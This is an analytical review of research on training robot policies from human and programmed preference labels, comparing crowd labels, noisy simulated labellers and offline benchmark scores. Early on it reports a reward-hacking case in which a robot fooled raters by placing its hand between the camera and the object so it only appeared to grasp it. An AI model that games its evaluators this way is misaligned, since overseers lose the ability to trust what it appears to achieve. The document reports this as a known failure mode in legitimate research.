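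The robot that trained on this formula also learned to flip, but OpenAI describes the result as "a lot less elegant" than the one from human feedback. People involved in the project made this judgement by eye from two short animations. It still fairly illustrates the method's appeal, because a person can reject an ugly landing at a glance without having to add a term to a formula. Neither animation shows whether the reward model learned what makes a good backflip.

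OpenAI also describes a case in which the labels rewarded the wrong behavior. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the camera and the object, and the raters approved because the robot appeared to be holding it. Thick white lines in the scene helped them judge depth and solved this particular problem. When there is no reward formula to check against, someone has to notice such behavior by watching.

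### Replications

Other people have repeated parts of the experiment, but none of the replications described here included its central test, which was to train the robots on human labels and score them with the hidden formula. Later comparisons of human and programmed labels mostly use newer algorithms.

Cao and colleagues ran the closest study. They trained Walker, Hopper, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant with 700 and 1400 labels, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO, for 30 million steps. They mainly studied a new kind of label that records how strongly the labeller prefers a clip, but they included ordinary comparisons as a baseline.

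With 1400 ordinary labels, the Swimmer policy reached a return of about 300, compared with about 150 for PPO trained on the benchmark's reward formula. The Walker policy scored roughly 500 points higher than PPO. On Cheetah both methods ended between 3000 and 3500, and on Hopper they were about level after 20 million steps. This agrees with the 2017 finding that training from comparisons can match or beat training directly on the reward. The Swimmer result also shows that PPO's return can be a weak reference, since a policy with twice that return was possible.

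Cao and colleagues call their labels human, but their method section describes a program that imitates a person by always choosing the clip with the higher reward. Their labelling interface also displayed the rewards next to the clips, so a person could have chosen by comparing them. Either way, the study supports the results for programmed labels and adds little to those for human labels.

OpenAI released the system as open-source code, called RL-Teacher, in *Gathering human feedback*. The guide to *rl-teacher* suggests training Hopper on 1400 programmed labels as a check before collecting any human ones. Its examples of training with human feedback are new tricks, including a ballet-dancing Walker and a tap-dancing Cheetah, with the note "All videos are cherry-picked." The videos show what the method can do on a good run, but not how often it succeeds.

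*Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, a tutorial from Toloka, which sells crowdsourced labelling, also teaches Hopper to backflip. Its budget is 9000 comparisons, ten times as many as in 2017. It recommends asking three to five workers about each pair and taking the majority answer. The tutorial shows the result in a video but reports no score. Nobody tested whether fewer labels would have been enough, so the larger budget doesn't show that crowds are ten times less efficient.

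*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a double backflip learned from 1032 preferences in 34 minutes, or about two seconds per preference. The interface lets a person compare whole groups of clips, so a single judgement can produce several preferences. The same method taught Walker to do the splits with 616 preferences in 40 minutes. These results suggest that the original backflip was not a fluke, although they again rely on people judging the behaviour by eye.

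Rahtz's reproduction included none of the MuJoCo robots. With programmed labels, its agents learned to move a dot to the middle of the screen and to play Pong. With human labels, they learned to stay alongside other cars in Enduro, starting from 500 comparisons of random behaviour. Rahtz notes that by the end the person has judged clips covering nearly every position of the car on the track, so the reward model may have memorised examples instead of learning a rule that holds in new situations.

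## Programmed labellers and human crowds on the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained only one policy per task on human labels, too few to compare human and programmed labels precisely. Most later papers test with programmed labels alone. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues had a crowd and a program label the same three tasks. The two sets of policies did about equally well while labelling continued, but the policies trained on the crowd's labels fell behind once labelling stopped.

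### What programmed labels can establish

Researchers use programmed labellers mainly because people are slow. A learning curve for PEBBLE averaged over ten runs, with 1,400 labels per run, takes 14,000 labels. A person who took three to five seconds per label would need 12 to 19 hours for that one curve, and a paper usually compares several methods on several tasks. A perfect programmed labeller also applies the same standard every time, so a difference between two methods cannot come from a change of rater.

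A high score with programmed labels shows that the method can recover the benchmark's reward formula, but that formula may favour the wrong behaviour. In *PEBBLE*, for example, a walker trained directly on the Control Suite's reward earned the maximum score while using only one leg. A program that labels behaviour with the same formula would not mark that gait down.

The program also detects smaller differences than a person can. It labels a segment with a total reward of 31.2 as better than one with 31.1, though the two would probably look identical to a person. The label is the same as it would be if the totals were 50 and 0.

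### Scores with perfect labels

With 1400 labels, PEBBLE's average performance over ten runs matched SAC's on the Control Suite's running cheetah, walking biped and walking quadruped. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO. On the Control Suite tasks, that version did not match PPO trained on the default reward, even with 2100 labels.

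Scores fall quickly when labels are scarce. In their earlier work on dynamics-aware rewards, Metcalf and colleagues measured PEBBLE's normalised return, averaged over training. On the two-legged walking task, it was 0.85 with 1,000 labels, 0.52 with 200 and 0.21 with 50. Sweeping an object into a hole was much harder, and PEBBLE scored 0.53 with 20,000 labels.

STAR, from 2025, is designed to learn from few labels. Bai and colleagues gave it 100 labels for the cheetah, 200 for the biped and 1000 for the quadruped. On the robot arm, they gave it 100 labels each for pressing a button and opening a window, and 4000 for sweeping. STAR averaged 0.881 of SAC's score on the walking and running tasks and 1.000 on the arm tasks, compared with 0.704 and 0.358 for PEBBLE.

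STAR makes two changes to training. The first deals with overconfidence. Under the usual loss, the reward model can always reduce its error a little by pushing the totals of the preferred and rejected segments further apart. STAR softens each label $y$ to

$$y_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon\,(1-y)$$

so that the loss is smallest when the totals differ by $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 2.2. The second change keeps the policy close to actions that the replay buffer supports, because the Q-function tends to overrate actions it has little data on. During training on the cheetah, two earlier improvements on PEBBLE overestimated future reward by 32% and 25%, and STAR by 7%.

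The cheetah's return was highest, at 713.5, with both softened labels and the limit on the policy. It fell to 609.2 without softened labels, 579.7 without the limit and 491.5 without either. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

A person could give 100 labels in five to eight minutes, so budgets like these would make human training practical. But it is unknown whether 100 human labels would train the cheetah as well as 100 programmed ones. The STAR experiments that trained a policy live on human answers taught new skills, such as prowling and a high jump, with 50 labels per skill, and the results are videos without default-reward scores.

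### Labellers that make mistakes

Perfect labels are unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues built flawed labellers into B-Pref. A single formula gives the probability that the program prefers segment 1:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^1,a_t^1)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^1,a_t^1)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^2,a_t^2)\big)}$$

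The formula that generates the labels resembles the one used to train the reward model, but here $r$ is the default reward. $H$ is the number of steps in a segment, $\beta$ sets how reliably the program picks the better segment, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight. Each flawed labeller differs from the perfect one in only one way.

| Labeller | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
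| Perfect | Always picks the higher total | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Random | Sometimes picks the lower total, mostly when the totals are close | $\beta = 1$ |
| Short-sighted | Gives most weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Mistaken | Reverses answers at random | 10% of answers |
| Skipping | Declines when both totals are low | Threshold rises with the policy's return |
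| Undecided | Calls a tie when the totals are close | Threshold rises with the policy's return |

The random labeller picks the better segment 73% of the time when the segments' total rewards differ by 1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. A 50-step segment in the Control Suite can total up to 50, so this labeller rarely gets an obvious pair wrong. The mistaken labeller can get even an obvious pair wrong, such as by preferring a fall to a good stride. The short-sighted labeller gives about two thirds of the weight to the last ten of the 50 steps.

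The thresholds for skipping and ties are both a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per segment. If the policy's return is 800 over 1000 steps, it averages 40 per 50-step segment, so both thresholds are 4. The undecided labeller then calls a tie when the two segments' total rewards differ by less than 4, and the skipping labeller declines to choose when neither total reaches 4.

B-Pref presents its results as charts. Metcalf and colleagues later tested PEBBLE with the same kinds of labeller and published numerical results, although their skipping labeller discards 10% of pairs at random. These results are normalised returns, averaged over training and over ten runs.

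| Labeller | Biped, 500 labels | Biped, 1000 labels | Quadruped, 2000 labels | Button press, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Short-sighted | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Mistaken | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Skipping | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Undecided | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

The standard deviations range from 0.13 to 0.26, so the small differences mean little. Labelling errors lower performance most consistently. On the quadruped, 2000 labels with 10% errors trained a policy about as well as 500 correct labels, which scored 0.56. On the biped, 1000 labels with errors worked about as well as 500 correct ones.

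The random labeller hurt performance badly on the quadruped but only slightly elsewhere. It makes more errors when the two reward totals are close, and the quadruped task may have had more such pairs.

The undecided labeller did at least as well as the perfect one in every column. Lee and colleagues also found that ties helped on the quadruped. One likely reason is that when two segments are almost equal, a tie trains the reward model to score them equally, while the perfect labeller still picks a winner and so trains the model to exaggerate a trivial difference.

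How much bad labels lower the score also depends on the method. Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward model that also learned to predict the robot's next state. With 2000 labels from the random labeller on the quadruped, it scored 1.0, compared with 0.56 for plain PEBBLE. With the mistaken labeller it scored 0.70, far below the 1.3 it reached with perfect labels.

These columns are probably a poor guide to results with human raters. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each flaw on its own may not match real behaviour, and a person might be short-sighted, undecided and occasionally careless at once.

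### Errors that depend on what the clip shows

The mistaken labeller is equally likely to get any pair wrong. People probably make more errors on some pairs than on others, for example when two clips look alike or differ only in a small detail. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built programmed labellers with errors of this kind. In one version, the probability $N$ of a wrong answer depends on the distance between the two segments:

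$$N(\sigma^1,\sigma^2) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert \sigma^1 - \sigma^2 \rVert^2}\right)$$

The labeller is wrong 4% of the time at a distance of 5 and 25% of the time at a distance of 2. Another version ties the errors to differences in motor torque, on the reasoning that large torques can make movement look unstable and hard to judge. A third reverses the labels on the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain.

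Li and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 40% of the labels and trained policies with RIME, a method that detects and filters out wrong labels. They ran each test five times, on three Control Suite robots and three arm tasks. In some settings these errors hurt RIME much more than random errors did, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. A filter can catch an isolated error because it is inconsistent with the labels on similar pairs, but there is no such inconsistency when the labels on similar pairs are all wrong in the same way.

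On the two-legged walker, patterned errors tied to torque did less harm to RIME than random errors did, and the difference grew as the error rate rose.

Some of these labellers also make more errors than a confused person would. Someone who cannot tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. In the formula above, $N$ reaches 1 when the distance is 1 or less, so the labeller picks the worse segment every time. The version based on the reward model's uncertainty also reverses every label it selects. Results from these versions therefore probably overstate the harm from honest confusion.

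Li and colleagues also used language models as labellers and found a similar pattern of errors. They take this as a sign that such labellers resemble people, but they would need to compare these errors with people's to support that.

### A crowd and a program train the same robot

Metcalf and colleagues compared a human crowd with a programmed labeller by training the Control Suite's two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one policy from the crowd's labels, one from a perfect programmed labeller's and one from the default reward. All three used SAC for 500,000 steps, with the same settings within each task.

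Each policy trained on labels received 1000 of them, in ten rounds of 100. The first round came after 10,000 steps of random movement and unsupervised exploration, and the last at step 190,000. In each round, the crowd judged 200 pairs of clips to ensure at least 100 were usable. Fifty people judged each pair, choosing the first clip, the second, a tie or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, and the researchers dropped pairs for which it was "cannot tell". They never dropped more than 27 pairs in a round.

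The crowd had 2033 members from 46 countries, who gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total. Each label combines answers from 50 people, so it should contain far fewer slips than one person's answer. These conditions favour human labels, and few projects could afford to reproduce them.

For walking, the crowd received the instructions that Christiano and colleagues had written for their walker. The researchers wrote similar instructions for standing and running.

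The results below average ten seeds and give the normalised return over each period.

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two sources of labels performed about the same until labelling ended. Afterwards, the programmed labels did better on all three tasks, by 0.35 on standing, 0.11 on walking and 0.07 on running. The reported spread for this period is between 0.03 and 0.05, so the gap is clear on standing but much less certain on running.

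The spread probably understates the uncertainty about human labels, because the ten versions of the crowd's dataset are random halves of one pool of labelled pairs. It reflects how much the choice of pairs matters, but not how much the results would change with new raters.

#### The crowd's early lead

After the first round, each policy produces its own clips, so the crowd and the program no longer judge the same behaviour. The researchers therefore ran a test on the first round, when the clips were identical. They trained reward models on each set of labels, used those models to train policies for 20,000 steps, and compared the scores. They also tried keeping only the 100 pairs on which the raters agreed most, or only the 100 on which they agreed least.

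| Labels from the first round | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Crowd, random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Crowd, highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Crowd, lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Policies trained on the crowd's labels scored higher than those trained on the program's on every task, though by only 0.05 on running. The scores are relative to SAC at the same early stage of training, so a score of 1.01 on running means only that the policy did as well as a reference policy that had barely begun to learn. The crowd's lead was also brief, since it disappears when the scores are averaged over the first 190,000 steps.

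The crowd's most common answer matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The program never labelled a pair as a tie in this round, so the mismatches include every tie as well as the opposite answers. Despite the low agreement on running, policies trained on the two sets of labels scored almost equally, so label agreement is a poor guide to how well a policy will do.

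Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties. The results with imperfect labellers support this explanation. On the walking task with 500 labels, the undecided program scored 0.84 and the perfect one 0.74. If ties are the whole explanation, the lead comes from a weakness in the perfect labeller and not from any special human insight. Running the undecided program on the same first-round clips would show whether this is so, but the experiment used only the perfect one.

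#### More agreement did not mean better policies

Raters agreed more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The crowd's labels therefore did best relative to the program's when the raters agreed least.

Keeping only the pairs with high agreement, as a way to clean the labels, produced worse policies than a random selection did on standing and walking. On running it produced a small gain that was within the margin of error. Pairs with low agreement gave worse results still on all three tasks, so disagreement is not useful in itself. The most likely explanation for the high-agreement result is that nearly everyone agrees on the easy pairs, and a reward model trained only on those learns little about the rest. The test was also fairly imprecise, because with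 only 173 usable pairs, the high-agreement and low-agreement sets had 27 pairs in common.

A less drastic approach would keep every pair and use the vote shares as labels. A vote of 28 to 22 would become 0.56 and 0.44, which the training loss can handle. Metcalf and colleagues instead trained on majority labels, which are the same for a 28 to 22 vote as for a 50 to 0 vote.

### Why the crowd fell behind

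Metcalf and colleagues' explanation is that people cannot guide a policy as well as the programmed labeller can once the policy's behaviour is close to the target. The program can still measure which of two nearly correct strides earns more reward when they look alike to a viewer.

This fits the walking task reasonably well. The crowd agreed with the program less often in the last two rounds, around when the policies diverged. By the last round, ties were about as common as preferences.

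This explanation fits standing less well, and standing has by far the largest gap. Ties on that task became steadily rarer, and by the eighth round raters agreed strongly on most pairs. If they could not tell the clips apart, they should have split their votes or called more ties. The researchers suggest that choosing may have become easier as training went on, which does not fit well with their explanation. Yet over the whole of training, the crowd's labels matched the program's least on standing.

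When human labellers agree with one another but not with the reward formula, they are probably applying a different standard. The Control Suite's reward for standing depends on the height and tilt of the torso. A person judging standing might also care whether the robot keeps still or looks about to topple. These differences would matter little early in training, when most clips show the robot on the floor, but more once every clip shows it upright. As with Ant, a programmed labeller that followed the written instructions would help show whether people are applying a different standard.

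The instructions may also explain the walking policy's gait. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on the crowd's labels for walking actually runs, with both feet off the ground at once. The policy trained for running may keep one foot down. The walking policy's running gait doesn't explain its lower score, because the Control Suite's walking reward gives full marks for any speed above 1 metre per second. Neither the instructions nor the reward formula requires a walking gait, so a crowd told to put movement to the right first could follow its instructions perfectly and still train a policy that runs.

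Another possible cause is that labelling stopped at step 190,000. The policy then trained for 310,000 more steps with no corrections to the reward model, and could drift into behaviour that no one had judged. Metcalf and colleagues say that the crowd's reward models generalised less well to such behaviour. If so, the weakness may come from all ten rounds of labels and not just the last few. Because the experiment stopped at ten rounds, it doesn't show whether further labelling by the crowd would have closed the gap.

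People and programs label different clips, which complicates all of these explanations. A policy that improves slowly produces worse clips for its raters to compare, which can slow its improvement further. Stored recordings avoid this problem because people and programs can label the same clips throughout.

Metcalf and colleagues consider programmed labels good enough for developing and comparing methods, at least until labelling ends. However, they trained only one method on both human and programmed labels, so their experiment does not show whether two methods would rank in the same order with each. The late gap also affects the score at the end of training, which is the one papers usually report.

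### Other studies with outside participants

*Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts. The count is approximate because the survey's table lists one paper under both "yes" and "no". In *PEBBLE*, the human trainers were the researchers themselves, who knew what the algorithm needed.

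Muslimani and Taylor ran a study with 16 participants, 12 of whom had a background in AI or machine learning. It used two tasks simpler than walking. In one, a motor must swing up a hanging pole and balance it; in the other, the pole is attached to a cart that moves left and right. Seven people gave 40 labels each for the first task, and twelve gave 48 each for the second; three people did both. Participants watched two-second clips and could replay them as often as they liked.

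The researchers tested a way to reduce the number of labels needed. Before asking people any questions, they collected poor behaviour, such as random movement, and trained the reward model to give all of it the lowest possible reward, so people didn't have to teach the model that such behaviour is bad. Policies trained this way did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final score or learning speed.

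On the cart task, the new method performed about equally well with human and programmed labels. The crowd study also found the two to be close while labelling continues, but it used the majority answer of 50 people, whereas here each policy learned from one person's answers. However, the task is easy and the groups are small. On the task without a cart, final returns averaged 642 for participants with a computer science background and 328 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

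The researchers also told these participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swings higher, and said that a pole spinning rapidly in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. For the pole without a cart, the Control Suite gives a reward of 1 when the pole is within 30 degrees of upright and 0 otherwise. A spinning pole passes through that zone on every turn and earns some reward, while one that barely moves at the bottom earns none. A programmed labeller would therefore prefer the spinning pole, but a participant who followed the advice would usually choose the one that barely moves.

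## Scores on fixed datasets and what they show about the learned reward

Many recent papers use human labels to train policies on fixed datasets from D4RL or Meta-World, usually with IQL. Several report scores close to those of policies trained on the true reward. On some datasets, however, policies trained on a reward with no information about the task score nearly as well.

Many of the results below use two mixed sets of D4RL recordings. "Medium-replay" contains everything a half-trained policy did while learning, and "medium-expert" is an equal mix of half-trained and expert behaviour.

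Unlike normalised return, D4RL's 0-to-100 score measures every policy against the same expert, however poor the recordings are, so a score of 50 may be the best the recordings allow. To find out whether labels can replace the benchmark's reward formula, researchers have to train the same algorithm on the same recordings with the true rewards and compare the two scores.

### Scores from human labels

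Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed how the reward model reads a clip. Instead of adding up the steps' rewards with equal weight, theirs gives a clip the score

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A fall can then count for more than the fifty ordinary steps before it, as it probably would for a viewer. The weights only help to fit the labels. The policy trains on $\hat r_t$ alone.

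The results below average eight runs per dataset. The arm tasks use success rates.

| Tasks (four datasets each) | True reward | Usual reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker | 84.37 | 62.43 | 83.72 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 49.35 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | 72.81 | 74.66 |

On Hopper and Walker, the Preference Transformer reached 99% of the score obtained with the true reward. In the mazes it reached 84%, and most of the shortfall came from one large maze, where it scored 19.63, compared with 44.38 for the true reward.

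The average here understates how well the usual reward model can do, because it includes a score of 11.56 on Hopper medium-replay. Hejna and Sadigh later raised that score to 70.2 with careful tuning, which would bring the model's average on Hopper and Walker to about 77.

Kim and colleagues describe the labellers as "real human teachers", but there may have been very few of them. One person following fixed rules produced all the Walker labels that Hejna and colleagues used, and those labels appear to belong to the same collection. If so, the near-match shows that labels from one consistent person can replace the benchmark's reward formula. Learning from one such person is easier than learning from a varied group.

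*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from a crowd. 100 people contributed to its walking, running and maze labels, which come from Uni-RLHF, a labelling platform published in 2024 with large sets of labels. People in a crowd may apply different standards, with some caring more about a stable gait and others about speed, and a single reward model has to average them. PrefMoE has four reward models that share their early layers. A small network takes the whole clip as input and sets a weight for each model, and the reward at each step is the weighted average of the four models' outputs.

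On six datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper, the usual reward model averaged 60.7 and a transformer with one reward model averaged 77.4. PrefMoE's six scores average 83.5, although the paper reports 84.3. With labels from ten people, one reward model did about as well as four, but the advantage of using four grew with the number of people. This supports the idea that people in the crowd had different standards. The comparison includes no scores for the true reward, so it ranks the reward models but doesn't show how close any of them comes to it.

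*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from only ten labelled pairs of clips. Its method, VOTP, uses a video model trained on footage of everyday human activity to match unlabelled clips with labelled ones that look similar. Suppose a labeller preferred clip B to clip A, and VOTP has to label new clips C and D. It matches C with A and D with B at a strength of 0.4 each, and C with B and D with A at 0.1 each. Since 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 is positive, VOTP labels D as better than C. It considers 10,000 unlabelled pairs on D4RL and 50,000 on Meta-World, and keeps the labels with the highest scores.

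Luu and colleagues compared programmed and human labels on seven datasets. They took the human labels for D4RL from Kim and colleagues and recruited four people without a robotics background to label the Meta-World tasks. Policies trained on programmed labels scored 78.6 on average, and those trained on human labels scored 75.5. More than three quarters of the difference comes from Walker medium-expert, where the score fell from 108.1 with programmed labels to 90.8 with human labels. On Hopper medium-expert, the score was slightly higher with human labels, at 109.3 against 105.7. On each arm task, the two scores differed by less than two points, well within the variation between runs.

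Sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole both have a programmed score of 57.6 ± 5.4, which looks like a copying error. The paper's main results also give 57.6 for sweeping, but with a spread of 7.4, so the mistake is probably only in the spread.

The comparison leaves out Hopper medium-replay. Luu and colleagues report that programmed labels were ineffective there even in large numbers, so they used human labels in their main results. The policy trained with human labels scored 91.1, compared with 87.5 for the policy trained with the true reward.

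The true-reward score also varies between papers. For IQL trained on the true rewards of Hopper medium-expert, Kim and colleagues report 73.55, with a standard deviation of 41, and Luu and colleagues report 104.5. A policy trained on human labels that scored 90 would be well above the first figure but well below the second.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) looked for datasets on which a constant or all-zero reward fails, because good results on other datasets are not evidence that a learned reward is useful. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) searched 17 D4RL datasets this way. They replaced every recorded reward with either zero or a constant equal to the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. On Hopper medium, the policy's return was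 1152 with the true rewards and 1193 with the constant reward. On HalfCheetah medium, the returns were 4096 and 3984.

They then measured how much of the policy's performance depended on the reward:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{true} - \text{best baseline}}{\text{true} - \text{worst baseline}}$$

The baselines are the constant reward, the zero reward and a random policy. In a small maze, the true reward gave a score of 104.4 and the baselines ranged from 49.5 to 56.5, so the degradation was 87%. Only five of the 17 datasets reached the 20% threshold: two mazes, a traffic simulation, one kitchen task and HalfCheetah recordings of random behaviour.

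Some of these results reflect the training algorithm more than the recordings. Shin and colleagues' main results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR). Trained with the true reward on HalfCheetah expert recordings, AWR returned only 468, compared with 12,135 for D4RL's expert. Results from an algorithm that performs this poorly with the correct reward cannot show that the reward is unnecessary.

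*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence. The team trained around 16,000 policies with five algorithms and used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The D4RL scores below are for ATAC, an algorithm that strongly discourages behaviour outside the recordings.

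| Recordings | Score of the recordings themselves | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

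On Hopper medium, policies trained with each of the three wrong rewards scored higher than those trained with the true reward, and about twice as high as the recordings. Policies trained only to imitate the recordings scored just 53.3, so copying cannot explain the result.

Li and colleagues trace it to caution in the algorithm combined with a helpful bias in the recordings:

1. The recordings don't show what follows an unfamiliar action, so the algorithm assumes the worst and gives that action a very low value.
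2. Earlier actions that lead towards unfamiliar situations also get low values. The policy therefore learns to stay among recorded situations for as long as it can, whatever reward it receives there. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct.
3. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls. Falling therefore takes the policy out of the recorded situations, while hopping keeps it among them.
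4. The recorded robot was usually moving forward when it stayed up, so a policy that survives also moves forward and scores well under the true reward.

ATAC's settings show why even a reversed reward can work. The lowest value it allows is twice the discounted total of receiving the worst reward forever. If the worst reward is −4 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, hopping forever is worth at least −4/(1 − 0.99), or −400. Behavior outside the recordings can be valued as low as −800, so hopping remains the better choice even though its reward is negative.

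The same caution does not help on HalfCheetah medium-expert. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so a policy can run slowly or fast and still stay within the recordings, and only the reward can favour running fast. The expert recordings contain little besides good running, so any policy that stays close to them scores well.

IQL, which most of the human-label studies use, can also do well without a reward, for a simpler reason. It imitates each recorded action with the weight

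$$\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours better actions. If every reward is zero, $Q$ and $V$ are both zero and every weight is 1, so IQL becomes plain imitation. Luu and colleagues' results agree with this. On Walker medium-expert, IQL scored 100.7 with zero rewards and imitation scored 100.4.

Li and colleagues' scores for wrong rewards are somewhat inflated. They chose settings for each dataset and reward by checking scores under the true reward, which someone without its formula could not do. They also removed the steps in which Hopper and Walker fall. This made little difference to ATAC with the true reward on most datasets, but IQL's true-reward score on Walker medium-expert dropped from 111.0 to 28.0, so their wrong-reward results for IQL on these two robots are hard to interpret.

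For the Meta-World experiments, Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that each episode ended when the arm succeeded, and they marked success as a final state. Failed attempts ran out of time, so they looked like leaving the data. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one. In the original tasks every recording lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues do not expect the same bias there.

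### Human labels compared with no reward

Luu and colleagues ran the wrong-reward test on their own datasets, so their scores with human labels can be compared with scores from a reward of zero. The last column shows how much of the gap between the zero-reward and true-reward scores the human labels closed.

| Dataset | Zero reward | True reward | VOTP with human labels | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
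| Hopper medium-replay | 28.0 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 106% |
| Hopper medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.5 | 109.3 | 109% |
| Walker medium-replay | 19.4 | 72.6 | 59.4 | 75% |
| Walker medium-expert | 100.7 | 109.9 | 90.8 | below zero reward |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 79.2 | 85.6 | 133% |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 83.2 | 70.4 | 42% |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 99% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 46.6 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 54% |

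A score of 90.8 on Walker medium-expert is lower than IQL achieved with no reward at all. Training on the true reward adds only nine points there, about as much as scores vary between runs. A bad reward can still do damage, since training on the reversed reward gave a score of 20.9. A high score on this dataset therefore shows that the learned reward is not badly wrong, but not that it contains useful information. The small gain from even the true reward also explains why all the reward models that Kim and colleagues tested scored between 108 and 111 on this dataset.

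The two medium-replay datasets are much more informative. They contain both early stumbling and competent movement, and imitating all of it gives a poor policy. Human labels raise the score from 28.0 to 91.1, so the reward model must have learned a good deal from them about which behaviour is better. Kim and colleagues' near-match also holds without Walker medium-expert. On the other three datasets, the Preference Transformer averages 74.9 and the true reward 76.6.

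Results on the arm tasks fall in between. On the drawer task, training with the learned reward scores 70.4, which is 85% of the true-reward score, but imitation without a reward already reaches most of that score.

Whether a dataset is a good test of rewards also depends on the algorithm. On Hopper medium-replay, Shin and colleagues found no degradation with AWR, whereas IQL lost about two thirds of its score when Luu and colleagues set the rewards to zero. HalfCheetah medium-expert is a good test with both ATAC and IQL. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL scored 94.8 there with the true reward and 56.5 with zero reward. The mazes with the four-legged robot are probably good tests too, because policies trained with two reward models fitted to the same human labels scored 19.38 and 65.25 in one of them.

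The zero-reward results also affect how to interpret tests with bad labels. When Yuan and colleagues reversed an extra 30% of the crowd's labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its average score. They attribute this to the way it divides clips among its four reward models. But the average includes Walker medium-expert, where a policy needs almost no help from the reward, so part of the retained score may come from the recordings. Training on entirely random labels would show how large that part is.

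Li and colleagues propose making such checks routine. They estimate how much a dataset helps by comparing the best possible return, $J^*$, with the lowest return from the three wrong rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}})}$$

If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give values of about 12 for Hopper medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert. A large value means a good score is weak evidence about the reward.

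### What a high score says about the intended objective

On datasets where the reward affects the result, a score close to the one obtained with the true reward shows that the reward model ranks better recorded behaviour above worse. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour missing from the recordings. For example, a reward model might give high rewards to a Hopper sliding along on its back. If no recording shows this, a cautious algorithm keeps the policy away from it, and the mistake never affects the score. Live training gives less protection against such mistakes, which may be one reason the crowd-trained walkers fell behind after labelling stopped. Training a new policy on the learned reward and letting it explore freely would be a harder test of that reward.

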